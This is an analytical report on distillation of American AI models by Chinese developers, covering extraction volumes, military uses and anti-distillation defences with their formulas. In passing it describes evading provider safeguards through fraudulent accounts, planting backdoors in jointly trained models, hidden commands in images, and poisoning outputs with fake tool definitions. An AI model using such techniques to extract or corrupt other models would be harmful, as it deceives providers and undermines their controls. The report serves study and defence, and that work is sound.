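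The most useful comparison is with the data that DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. It contained 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. In *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, written shortly after the model's release, Epoch AI assumed about 800,000 examples averaging 8,000 tokens and estimated 6.4 billion, the figure CNAS uses. Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis used the same number of examples with an average of about 5,000 tokens and got 4 billion, which is closer. These totals count each example once, although DeepSeek trained on the data two or three times.

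The table applies Lambert's assumption to each company's exchanges.

| Data | Tokens, in billions | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 1,510 to 3,775 | Exchanges at an assumed length |
| MiniMax, February report | 130 to 325 | Exchanges at an assumed length |
| Moonshot, February report | 34 to 85 | Exchanges at an assumed length |
| DeepSeek, February report | 1.5 to 3.8 | Exchanges at an assumed length |
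| Olmo 3 | 20 | Finished fine-tuning data |
| R1's students | 4.3 | Finished fine-tuning data |

Lambert's figure of 150 to 400 billion tokens is about 35 to 93 times the data used for R1's students. CNAS writes that even if the three companies had divided the total equally, each share would exceed R1's data "by orders of magnitude." An equal share would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times the figure CNAS uses, so "about ten times" would be more accurate. The real shares were also very unequal, and DeepSeek's in February was smaller than the dataset it had already made from its own model.

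The comparison probably overstates how much useful data the campaigns collected, because the R1 figure counts only finished training data. DeepSeek had its model write several answers to each question and discarded the wrong ones. The campaign figures count everything the companies received, including grades, failed attempts and answers they never used.

Long tasks could inflate the figures further, because each new request in a multi-step task usually repeats the conversation so far. If a task has ten steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the provider processes 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 20,000 at the tenth, for a total of 110,000. Only 20,000 of those tokens are new text. It therefore matters a great deal whether an exchange is nearer 2,000 tokens or 25,000, and Anthropic has not published the length.

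If only 1% of the tokens in the lower estimate became training data, Alibaba would still have 15 billion, more than three times the data used for R1's students. The largest campaigns may have been limited by how well the companies chose their questions and fitted the answers into their own training, and probably not by the volume of data. The published counts are incomplete because they include only campaigns that somebody detected and disclosed.

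The agencies call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Epoch AI estimated the cost of V3's main training run at $5.3 million, based on the amount of text and hardware used, and saw no evidence that DeepSeek had under-reported. Both can be right, because the figure covers only computing time for one run and leaves out data, salaries and experiments. Buying the data would have added little, since 4.3 billion tokens would have cost about $260,000 at the $60 per million that OpenAI charged for o1's output. Distilling mostly saves a developer the cost of the research and computing that produced the teacher.

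### Did distillation narrow the gap?

A US official familiar with talks between American and Chinese regulators in July 2026 told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At the talks, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment.

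The gap between Chinese and American models may not have narrowed much. In April 2026, Epoch AI guessed that the gap in capability had not changed much, because the gap in computing power had not changed much either. It quoted Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, who suspected that the gap was "actually widening". Distillation could still have mattered, since Chinese companies might have fallen further behind without it. Anthropic makes a similar argument, saying that observers mistake capabilities taken from American models for Chinese innovation and so wrongly conclude that American controls on chip exports have failed.

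Epoch AI's view is between the two sides. It thinks distillation saves developers a lot of computing, but it also lists other ways a company with few chips can keep up. DeepSeek devised its own efficient training methods, and several laboratories built reasoning models within months of learning from OpenAI's o1 that it could be done.

### The argument that distillation only starts a skill

Nathan Lambert made the most detailed case that distillation has a limited effect in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He writes that developers use distilled data mainly in fine-tuning, where roughly a million questions with good answers can give a model an initial ability in a kind of reasoning. Getting close to the best Chinese models, he says, then takes much more data and a long period of reinforcement learning.

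Fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions can greatly help later reinforcement learning, because a model gets a useful signal on a problem only if at least one of its attempts succeeds. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. It will solve about 0.16% of the problems at least once and learn almost nothing from the rest. If fine-tuning first raises the chance of success to 1 in 20, the model will solve about 56% of the problems at least once.

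A model that already succeeds 30% of the time will, over repeated attempts, solve more than 99% of the problems at least once, so a better starting point adds little. By this reasoning, distillation is most valuable in fields that are new to the student. Lambert's example is a test of research-level physics on which American models are far ahead. In the February article, Lambert also accepted that distillation can produce "massive performance boosts" in a skill the developer has no process for training.

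Developers can also start without a teacher. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from its base model with reinforcement learning alone, then used some of R1-Zero's cleaned-up answers to prepare R1 for its next round of training. According to Epoch AI, these answers made that training more stable and the model's reasoning easier to read. For a company that can do this, using another developer's model as a teacher saves time and computing but isn't essential. R1-Zero is imperfect evidence, though, because any base model trained on recent web text has probably been trained on some other models' answers.

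Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The teams behind Olmo 3 and OpenThoughts, a public collection of reasoning data, had trouble updating their methods to use the strongest models, and a smaller one often worked better. The companies in the reported campaigns still seem to expect more from the newest models. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, and Anthropic says that Zhipu tried Fable, Anthropic's top public model, before giving up and using others.

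Lambert also expects the effect to shrink as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final ability. But a teacher can help with reinforcement learning too. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help develop training environments, and that Zhipu used it to write tasks, solutions and tests and to judge its models' outputs. Lambert counters that the number of samples was very small, that grading by another model is messy, and that the strongest models cost too much to use this way. "Very small" fits the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek better than it fits the September counts. Anthropic does not break the September counts down by use, so they don't show how many exchanges went toward reinforcement learning.

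The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks the timing means that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Kratsios made the same accusation as the agencies that month. A few weeks would leave little time to collect data and train on it. Anthropic's September report mentions one distillation case involving Fable or its more restricted Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable that it describes is Zhipu's. Moonshot might have obtained Fable's answers somewhere Anthropic could not see, but the public evidence for a large effect on K3 is weak.

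Some people cite the way Chinese models write as evidence of distillation. Several have introduced themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to fine-tuning on text in which Claude's habits of phrasing recur. Epoch AI mentions an analysis of favourite words and phrases suggesting that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's. Epoch was unsure how much weight to give this, because it had also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models had trained on DeepSeek's data. Such traces can show whose text a model was trained on, but they don't show how much ability it gained, as was also true of the 2023 imitations of ChatGPT.

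### Would companies pay for something useless?

CNAS treats the effort the companies have put into distillation as evidence that it works. The companies are skilled, well funded and fiercely competitive, and CNAS writes that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they did not benefit from it.

The inference makes it hard to believe that distillation does nothing, but it doesn't establish a large effect, because cheap things are worth buying even when they help only a little. If a campaign cost $10 million and saved $11 million of computing and labour, a sensible company would run it, even though its models would be barely better. Lambert notes that paying for answers also suits a company that has more money than chips. Moonshot and DeepSeek had a further reason to send requests to Claude, if Anthropic is right that they used its answers to serve their customers.

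CNAS offers three further pieces of evidence, starting with comments from people in the industry. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation is widespread. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers in the Reuters review similarly warned about depending on others' breakthroughs. These people know the industry well, but their remarks contain no measurements.

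The second is Epoch AI's work on R1's students, which shows what distillation can do when a developer owns the teacher.

American laboratories pay specialist companies for worked solutions by human experts and for training environments. China's equivalent industry is less developed, and CNAS's third piece of evidence is that this suggests Chinese developers get such data from American models instead. They may well do so, but the industry could be less developed because access to American answers is cheap. If Chinese companies lost that access, they could hire some of China's many scientists and engineers to write solutions, at a higher price and after some delay.

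### What a clean measurement would need

CNAS thinks the evidence already justifies action, but acknowledges that nobody can yet measure the effect of distillation directly. That would require training a Chinese company's model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without it. The difference in scores would be the data's contribution. Comparing a company's new model with its previous one doesn't isolate this effect, because the company will also have changed its design, its other data and its computing budget.

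This experiment requires the baseline model, the company's own training data and the distilled data, and an outside analyst has none of them. The company holds the first two, and the distilled data came from several American providers, each of which saw only part of it. The runs would also be expensive. CNAS puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars today and cites an Epoch AI projection of more than $1 billion by 2027. The result might soon be out of date, because the value of a teacher that grades answers probably differs between problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve and those that take 10 million.

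Test scores of finished models can't replace the experiment. Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests such as SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real programming problems, than on ARC-AGI, which uses abstract puzzles. One would expect this pattern if programming skill is easier to distil, but also if Chinese companies had focused their limited computing on skills that customers pay for. CNAS concludes that nobody can tell these explanations apart without the inputs to the experiment.

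Even two perfect runs could give a misleading estimate. The model trained without distilled data may still have learned from earlier distilled models, or from another Chinese company's open-weight model that had done so. CNAS expects gains to spread in this way, and the experiment would then underestimate how much Chinese developers have gained from American models. The experiment could also overestimate how far cutting off access would set a company back, because a company that lost access would spend the money on experts, its own synthetic data or a different teacher instead.

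Smaller experiments are feasible now. DeepSeek, for example, compared a distilled 32-billion-weight Qwen model with one trained by reinforcement learning alone, although the two runs differed in more than the teacher's data. CNAS recommends controlled tests across different methods and model sizes as reference points, but warns that the results may not carry over to the largest training runs. Anthropic could provide a reference point by publishing the scores and sample sizes behind its claim of significant uplift.

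## Are distilled models used by armed forces?

Chinese military researchers have published experiments with distillation, and China's armed forces have asked companies for tools built on DeepSeek's models. No public document shows that any military system now in service was built using the answers of a protected American model.

Press reports often treat separate claims about military use as one. ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) has a headline about defence systems, but its evidence is a Reuters review of papers and patents. On a training page, the Royal Australian Air Force says distillation is already "accelerating" targeting and autonomous operations. The table lists the claims separately.

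| Claim | Best public evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Military researchers publish on distillation | Chinese journal papers that name their authors' military units | Strong |
| Armed forces use models whose developers are accused of distilling | Procurement notices that name DeepSeek, some of them with contract winners | Strong for requests and contracts, weaker for everyday use |
| Someone built a particular military system from a protected model's answers | A published research model that summarises computer code | Weak |

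### What military researchers have published

*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) concludes that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, is distilling models for military purposes. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, reviewed dozens of Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026. A Reuters review reported a day later in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) drew partly on Jamestown's material, so the two reviews are not independent.

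The clearest case comes from PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing. *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes using answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train a model with 350 million weights that writes one-sentence descriptions of what a piece of computer code does. Cheung thinks the unit may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because that force's unit numbers begin with 96.

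The work closely follows an open American study, *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization*, in which Su and McMillan (2023) trained a student of the same size on 2.15 million GPT-3.5 summaries in about ten hours on a workstation graphics card. Human raters preferred GPT-3.5's summaries 52% of the time and the student's 46%. The Chinese paper's English abstract is nearly identical to Su and McMillan's, including the motive that programmers who use ChatGPT must send their code to an untrusted third party. The Chinese paper is good evidence that a PLA unit has distilled an American model. The unit copied an ordinary office skill with a method that was already public.

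Another paper in Cheung's review has a weaker military connection. Li, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models Based on Chain of Thought*, trained student models with 60 million to 355 million weights on reasoning from an OpenAI model. Four of the five researchers work at Xidian University, and the fifth is at a university of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. The researchers tested the student models on academic puzzles and proposed no military use. No student model reached 20% on any of the four arithmetic tests, while the OpenAI teacher model scored between 79% and 98%.

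Two of the other papers have purposes other than giving a military model a teacher's skills. In one, researchers from two PLA universities and an unnamed unit distilled several models into a stand-in for developing attacks. Cheung presents the other, from the University of Science and Technology of China, as an attempt to hide distillation from a model's defences, but its title and Cheung's own note describe a way of planting a backdoor in a model that several parties train together.

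Three of Cheung's references also appear to be mixed up. The note for a study of commands hidden in pictures of tanks and warships cites a paper on watermarks, the note for a study of watermark removal cites a paper on classifying text, and the note for a text classifier distilled from Claude cites a paper on hidden commands. Cheung's descriptions may still be accurate, but readers will not find the Claude classifier, the most important of the three, by following its reference. Cheung says researchers at the North University of China, which has roots in the weapons industry, proposed the classifier for monitoring social media.

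These papers may understate current practice. Cheung estimates that Chinese journals publish work one to two years after researchers do it, so most of the experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Researchers also have reasons to keep their most useful military work out of public journals.

### What China's military has asked to buy

Procurement documents give better evidence of what the PLA wants to use. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) analysed more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026, *China's Military AI Wish List*). The requests cover translation, surveillance, cyber defence, target recognition and support for commanders' decisions.

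Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes. None was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues say the requests do not show whether suppliers produced anything workable or whether the PLA adopted it. They give no references for individual requests because the documents are sensitive and no longer online, so outsiders cannot easily check the quotations.

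That collection ends in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1. McFaul and Bresnick describe later requests in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cybersecurity training system that could work with DeepSeek. In August 2025 another unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, answering questions, drafting documents, analysing flight paths and comparing images. Other requests were proposals to use DeepSeek for coordinating groups of unmanned vehicles and for propaganda.

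The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (October 2025) found dozens of such notices over six months, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices of all kinds every day. Private companies had won most of the contracts. A contract is stronger evidence than a request, but it does not show that troops use the product. CNAS reports that Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese company on a system powered by DeepSeek.

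Chinese military experts disagree about how useful these models are. Some defence researchers have reported inconsistent response times, results that are hard to reproduce when the network is under stress, and tests too small to support firm conclusions. Others have warned of risky tactical suggestions, such as assigning targets too aggressively.

There is good evidence that the PLA is buying tools based on DeepSeek's models, and American companies and agencies accuse DeepSeek of distilling. That does not mean distillation made those models useful to the PLA. For example, the largest DeepSeek campaign that Anthropic has reported took place in July 2026, so it cannot have improved a model that a unit requested in March 2025. McFaul and Bresnick say only that the models were "reportedly" distilled from American ones.

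In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen advanced Nvidia chips to run "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, for research on how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. "DeepSeek-70B" is probably a distilled model, since the name best fits the Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's answers and then published. If so, its teacher was DeepSeek's own R1, and its base model came from the American company Meta.

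### Tracing a military system to a protected teacher

To show that someone built a military system from a protected model's answers, a document would have to identify the system, the teacher and the training data. There would also have to be some sign that the military used the system. Unit 96941's paper identifies its teacher and student, but nothing shows that the unit put the student into use. The procurement notices connect DeepSeek's models to military tasks but don't show how those models gained the skills those tasks require.

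A military can also build a specialised model without a protected teacher. In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) made ChatBIT by fine-tuning Meta's 13-billion-weight LLaMA model on about 100,000 military dialogue records they had collected online. Two of the researchers work at institutes of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. The team reported that ChatBIT answered military questions better than Vicuna, one of the 2023 imitations of ChatGPT. However, they scored answers by counting the words shared with a reference answer, which favours a model trained on text similar to the references.

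Weight safeguards would do little to prevent many of these uses, because developers don't normally block translation, document drafting or code summaries. A military that wants those functions can run an open-weight model as released. Distillation is more useful to it for making a model small enough to run on its equipment.

### Why small students suit military hardware

A model can run on a vehicle or drone only if its weights fit in the memory on board. A 4-billion-weight student compressed to half a byte per weight takes 2 gigabytes. R1 would take about 336 gigabytes at the same compression, far more than a small computer holds.

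Speed also depends on size. To write one token, the computer has to read every weight the model uses for that token. A computer that reads 100 gigabytes a second could write at most 50 tokens a second with the 4-billion-weight student, and about 6 with a 32-billion-weight student. Each read also takes energy, so a smaller model drains a battery more slowly.

A small student model can also work without a network connection. An enemy may jam the link between a drone and a data centre, and even a working link may be too slow for a decision that has to be made in seconds. Running the model locally keeps secret material away from outside companies, which was also Su and McMillan's stated reason for distilling GPT-3.5. It also means that a foreign provider cannot cut off access by closing the account.

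Engineers face the same problem with street cameras. Cheung describes how engineers at China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company, distilled large security models to run on processors inside cameras that pick out faces in low light. Most of the public-security projects in Cheung's review appear to have used Chinese teacher models.

Chinese military writing on this subject is sometimes unreliable. Jamestown Foundation cites experts at an army academy who considered R1 too large for small autonomous platforms and recommended DeepSeek's "more compact" V3, but R1 is built on V3 and has the same number of weights. One paper says DeepSeek's model is small enough for drones because it is an eighth of the size of GPT-4, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. Only a much smaller student model would fit on most drones.

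Small student models often lose factual knowledge and perform poorly on unusual inputs, which an enemy will try to produce.

### What a civilian teacher cannot supply

A student model distilled from a commercial language model can learn to write code, analyse text and break a problem into steps. But many of the PLA's requests depend on data that a civilian developer doesn't have, so the commercial model can't pass on what that data would have taught it.

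Several requests in CSET's collection seek better ways to recognise submarines by sound. A program learns to do this from recordings labelled with the vessel that made each noise, and navies keep such recordings secret. A language model may be able to explain how sonar works, but its written answers do not contain the recordings. The same is true of the infrared and radar data that help a missile distinguish its target from the background.

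Most of the targeting requests concern finding, identifying and tracking objects, which also requires current observations from satellites, drones and ships. Training that ended months ago can't provide a ship's current position. A civilian teacher also lacks classified knowledge, such as the exact performance of a weapon or the details of a war plan.

Engineers must then connect the model to military equipment. Military platforms use different hardware and message formats, and Probasco and colleagues describe moving sensor data between them as a difficult problem in itself. A distilled coding model could help engineers write the connecting software, but they would still need the specifications, the equipment and field tests.

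| Military function | What a civilian teacher can pass on | What the military must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Translation and analysis of documents | Most of the skill | The documents and specialist vocabulary |
| Writing and explaining software | Most of the skill | Its own code and specifications |
| Planning and decision support | General reasoning and drafting of options | Current positions, the state of its forces, and tests against exercises |
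| Cyber operations | Programming skill | Knowledge of particular networks and access to them |
| Recognising submarines, ships or aircraft from sensor data | Very little | Labelled sensor recordings |
| Guiding missiles or drones | Some help with software | Sensor data, hardware and field tests |

Distillation can still help with the last two rows if the military trains its own teacher model. A navy could train a large sonar model on its own recordings and distil it into one small enough for a torpedo. Commercial AI companies' anti-distillation measures would not affect this ordinary engineering use of distillation.

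### Other countries

Nearly all the public evidence concerns China, partly because the PLA publishes its requests and American think tanks study them. Other armed forces also use AI to support decisions. Probasco and colleagues mention the American Maven Smart System, Israel's Lavender and Gospel, and Ukraine's Delta, but don't say that any of these relies on a distilled model.

An American or allied military could also distil a model with the provider's permission, since OpenAI sells distillation tools to business customers. A brief search found no defence customer that has publicly reported doing this, but such a customer would have little reason to announce it. Permitted distillation would also leave none of the signs, such as fraudulent accounts, that exposed the Chinese campaigns. Armed forces elsewhere may also use distilled models unintentionally, because some popular small models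 were made by distillation.

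## Can a model's answers be made to teach less?

An answer that helps an honest user will usually help a student model too. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a mathematical proof, which a researcher might want for their own work and someone distilling the model might want as training data. If the provider leaves out steps, both get a worse proof.

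A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would score as well as the teacher. So if a developer alters the teacher's answers but keeps them good, a perfect imitator will still be good. Altering the answers can therefore only slow the student down, so that it needs more of them to reach the same level. That may still be useful, since real students are imperfect and their trainers have limited budgets.

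However, users and student models don't always need the same thing. Someone who asks how far a man drives in nine years may want only the number, while a student model learns far more from the working. A provider can withhold or degrade the reasoning trace and leave the final answer alone. Most anti-distillation defences, which change a model or its outputs to make the outputs poor training data, depend on this difference. The difference is small for a proof or a computer program, because the answer already contains most of the working. It disappears for users who want to check how the model reached its answer.

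### Hiding or summarising the trace

The simplest defence is to return less of the model's output. According to Libon and colleagues, OpenAI shows users only model-written summaries of its reasoning models' traces, and Anthropic does the same for Claude 4.

Allouah and colleagues compared how much a student model learned from different outputs of the three commercial models in their experiments. The student learned the most from full traces. It learned less from summaries, though still a useful amount, and generally learned the least from final answers alone.

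Withholding the trace removed nearly all of the student's gain on school arithmetic, but lowered its score on the harder MATH problems by at most about five points.

A provider can hide a model's full reasoning and show a summary instead. Users can then roughly follow the reasoning, but a student model can still learn from the summary which steps to take. If the provider removes the summary too, users can no longer see how the model reached its answer.

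Providers also use less visible measures. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The code summarised the reasoning the model wrote between tool calls. It also silently added definitions of made-up tools to the model's instructions, presumably so that a student model trained on recorded sessions would learn to call tools that don't exist.

### Antidistillation sampling

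A provider can also show the whole trace but choose its words so that they make poor training data. The best-known method, proposed in *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025), is designed to produce text that the teacher would plausibly write but that makes a student perform worse after training on it.

The provider doesn't know which model the student will be, so it uses a proxy student, a small model of its own. It then chooses a task to protect, such as mathematics, and measures the proxy's error on that task with a loss ℓ. For each token that the teacher could write next, the method estimates how the loss would change if the proxy trained on that token:

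Δ(token) = ℓ(θ_P + η ∇ln p_P(token)) − ℓ(θ_P)

Here θ_P denotes the proxy's weights, p_P(token) is the probability the proxy gives the token after the text so far, and η is the size of the training step. The gradient, ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. If Δ is positive, training on the token would make the proxy worse at the protected task.

The teacher then picks its next token with a probability proportional to

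exp(ln p_T(token) / τ + λ Δ(token)),

where p_T is the teacher's own probability, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. At λ = 0 this is ordinary sampling. Suppose, for illustration, that the temperature is 1, that the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and that λΔ is −0.5 for the more likely token and +0.5 for the other. Their weights become 0.6 × e^−0.5 = 0.36 and 0.4 × e^0.5 = 0.66. The token that the teacher thought less likely now appears 64% of the time.

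Computing Δ directly would be hopelessly slow, because a model can choose among tens of thousands of tokens and each one would need its own training step and test. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. For a very small step, Δ is proportional to the overlap between two directions in the proxy's weights: the direction that raises the loss, and the direction that makes the token more likely. This overlap is the same whichever direction one starts from. The provider can therefore compute g = ∇ℓ(θ_P) once, in advance, and use

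Δ̂(token) = [ln p(token; θ_P + εg) − ln p(token; θ_P)] / ε,

with a tiny ε. The weights θ_P + εg belong to a slightly damaged copy of the proxy. If the damaged copy finds a token more likely than the original proxy does, training on that token pushes a model towards the damage. The provider only has to run the two copies alongside the teacher.

In the experiments, the teacher was DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the proxy was a Qwen model with 3 billion, and the student was a Llama model with 3 billion. The defence worked even though the proxy and the student came from different families.

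Savani and colleagues compared antidistillation sampling with raising the teacher's temperature, which also makes traces less useful. On one test, raising the temperature left the student worse off than no distillation only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%. Antidistillation sampling had the same effect while the teacher still scored 70%. At strengths that leave the teacher at least 70% accurate on school arithmetic, Libon and colleagues summarise the trade-off as roughly a 40% loss for the student and a 20% loss for the teacher.

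That is a large loss of accuracy for a commercial model. Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10% relative fall would probably stop a provider from using the method. The method also slows generation. Allouah and colleagues found that it took 2.9 times as long as normal on school arithmetic and 3.9 times as long on MATH.

### What the method does to readable text

Accuracy figures don't capture all of the damage to a model's answers. One trace that Savani and colleagues published, generated at a mild setting, solves a problem about a girl saving for a wallet. It is written in natural prose and immediately corrects its only arithmetic error, but its final line calls the girl "Stingy Betty".

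With the strength set so that the teacher scored 70.8%, the model responded to a question about a painter's sales with a trace of stray words, followed by a statement that it was not designed to help with painting charges. It then solved the problem correctly. With the strength set so that the teacher scored 28.4%, the model responded to a question about beetles with long runs of repeated fragments in English and Chinese, but its final answer was still right.

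*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "anti-distillation hacking" for cases where a model keeps its score by giving the correct answer while its reasoning becomes incoherent. A test that counts only correct answers would show almost no loss from such a defence, even though the reasoning would be useless to a user who wanted to follow it. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) describes the same trade-off across this line of work, where large cuts in what a trace teaches often make the model less accurate and its language less natural.

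Allouah and colleagues designed a cheaper method that does less damage. Their "product of experts" combines the probabilities of the teacher and the proxy:

p(token) ∝ p_T(token)^(1−γ) × p_P(token)^γ

The strength γ runs from 0 (the teacher alone) to 1 (the proxy alone). If the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the proxy gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then a γ of 0.65 produces about 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16. The released text stays close to what a weaker model would have written, so a student has less to learn from it. The method needs no gradients and took 1.6 times the normal generation time on school arithmetic.

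Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded traces for readability, based on whether a reader could identify and check each step. The product of experts got more high grades than antidistillation sampling on both sets of problems. A person who graded 30 of the traces without knowing their origin largely agreed with Claude.

### Rewriting the trace

A provider can also let the teacher write normally and have a second model rewrite the result. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to rewrite the traces of the same 7-billion-weight teacher. They instructed it to keep each trace's final answer and general meaning but make the trace less useful for training. An automated search tried many versions of these instructions and kept those that most reduced the accuracy of several proxy students.

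The effect was much larger than that of antidistillation sampling. Student accuracy fell below 20% on both school arithmetic and MATH, a reduction of up to 61.3% compared with students trained on the unaltered traces. More capable students lost more accuracy, perhaps because they learned the corrupted reasoning more thoroughly.

The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on school arithmetic and 22% on MATH because the rewriter, a far larger model, corrected some of its mistakes. A company protecting its best model probably wouldn't see this gain, since it has no better model to do the rewriting. A weaker rewriter might introduce errors. Rewriting every answer also adds delay and computation.

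Ma and colleagues describe the rewritten traces as coherent, but Allouah and colleagues found that the method can seriously reduce a trace's quality. Making traces less useful for training conflicts with keeping them useful to readers, since a trace that teaches a model bad reasoning habits is a poor guide for a person checking the answer. According to Ma and colleagues, a gentler method from 2025, which removed the model's self-talk and put conclusions before the reasoning, preserved the meaning better but gave limited protection.

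### Protecting the logits

All the defences above protect text. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, consider a teacher that also returns its logits. They start from a measure of what a student can learn from logits beyond the correct next token. Let X be the text so far, Y the correct next token and Z the teacher's logits. The conditional mutual information

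I(X; Z | Y)

is the amount that the logits reveal about the text once the correct token is known. Two different sentences may both continue with "the", yet the teacher's scores for the other tokens will differ, and a student learns from those differences. If the logits did nothing except mark the correct token, the measure would be zero and distillation would be no better than ordinary training.

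To lower the measure, the researchers multiply the logits by a learned matrix M, which gives new logits Z′ = MZ. They prove that

I(X; Z′ | Y) ≤ I(X; Z | Y),

so the matrix can never add information. But the inequality doesn't guarantee that the matrix removes any. The two sides are equal whenever M is invertible, meaning that another matrix can undo it. Fang and colleagues build M as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, plus a small correction, and almost every matrix of that kind is invertible. The useful information may therefore still be there, in a form that an ordinary student finds harder to use.

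The practical effect comes from the two-part training of M. One part keeps the correct token's probability high. The other simulates distillation into a surrogate student and turns the resulting weight change away from the one the original logits would have caused. By the end of training, the two directions were about 102 degrees apart, so the student was no longer moving in a helpful direction.

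A 1.5-billion-weight Qwen student lost the most. It scored 50.95% on school arithmetic, down from 62.93% and below the 58.83% it reached by training on correct solutions without a teacher. On MATH, the teacher's accuracy fell from 53.8% to 50.4%, and a 3-billion-weight student's fell from 50.8% to 44.0%. The teacher's text remained fluent.

Even unprotected logits added only a few points to what these students learned from the correct solutions. The 3-billion-weight student would have scored 49.4% on MATH without the teacher, 1.4 points less than with the unprotected logits. A trainer who noticed the harm could discard the logits and lose only those 1.4 points. The method also matters less for leading hosted models, since few providers still return logits.

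### Adapters and changes of style

Two methods from autumn 2026 aim to make protection cheaper. Dao and colleagues train a small added component, an adapter, in advance, so that the provider doesn't have to run a proxy while the model writes. The adapter reads the teacher's last internal state h and adds a correction A(h) to its logits z:

z′ = z + δ A(h)

The strength δ runs from 0 to 1, and the provider can change it without retraining. During training, the researchers push a proxy student towards worse performance and train the adapter to favour the tokens to which the damaged proxy gives higher probability. They allow changes only among tokens that are already fairly likely, which prevents most of the gibberish. Other parts of the training keep the adapter close to the original model.

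These two aims can pull the adapter's weights in opposite directions. If u is the update that preserves usefulness and a is the update that hinders distillation, the combined update is u + w a, with

w = max(0, κ − (u · a) / |a|²).

The weight w falls, possibly to zero, when u already points the same way as a, and rises when u opposes a. The combined update therefore contains at least κ times the anti-distillation direction, however strongly the other objective pushes against it.

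When the teacher scored about 80% on school arithmetic, students scored 47.7% under the adapter and 50.8% under antidistillation sampling. Generating a batch of text took 31.5 seconds with the adapter, 89.2 with antidistillation sampling, and 25.8 with the unprotected teacher. An automated judge also rated the adapter's text more fluent.

Fluent text can still contain bad reasoning. In a blind check of 50 of the adapter's traces, 36 were strictly valid, compared with 31 of 50 for antidistillation sampling. That difference could be due to chance, and some of the faults may have come from the original model.

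*Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes a defense that changes the style of a model's answers only for users the provider already suspects of distillation. The defense is based on earlier evidence that distilled students gain much of their reasoning ability by copying the teacher's style.

They chose four styles: informal thinking aloud, dense technical jargon, a digression into an irrelevant problem, and a false start that the model later corrects. For each one, they averaged the difference between the model's internal states when it wrote in that style and when it wrote normally. This gives a direction v. While the model answers a suspected user, the provider shifts its internal state x at chosen layers:

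x′ = x + α |x| v / |v|

where α sets the strength and |x| is the length of x. The shift stays in proportion to the state, which keeps the style steady over a long answer. The method needs no proxy and little extra time, and switching styles between requests makes the change harder to recognise.

With Google's 12-billion-weight Gemma 3 as the teacher, students' accuracy fell by about 6% to 12% on school arithmetic and MATH, while the teacher's accuracy barely changed. Some single styles did more harm, and the digressions cut one student's accuracy on school arithmetic by up to 32%. The effect was much weaker on multiple-choice questions.

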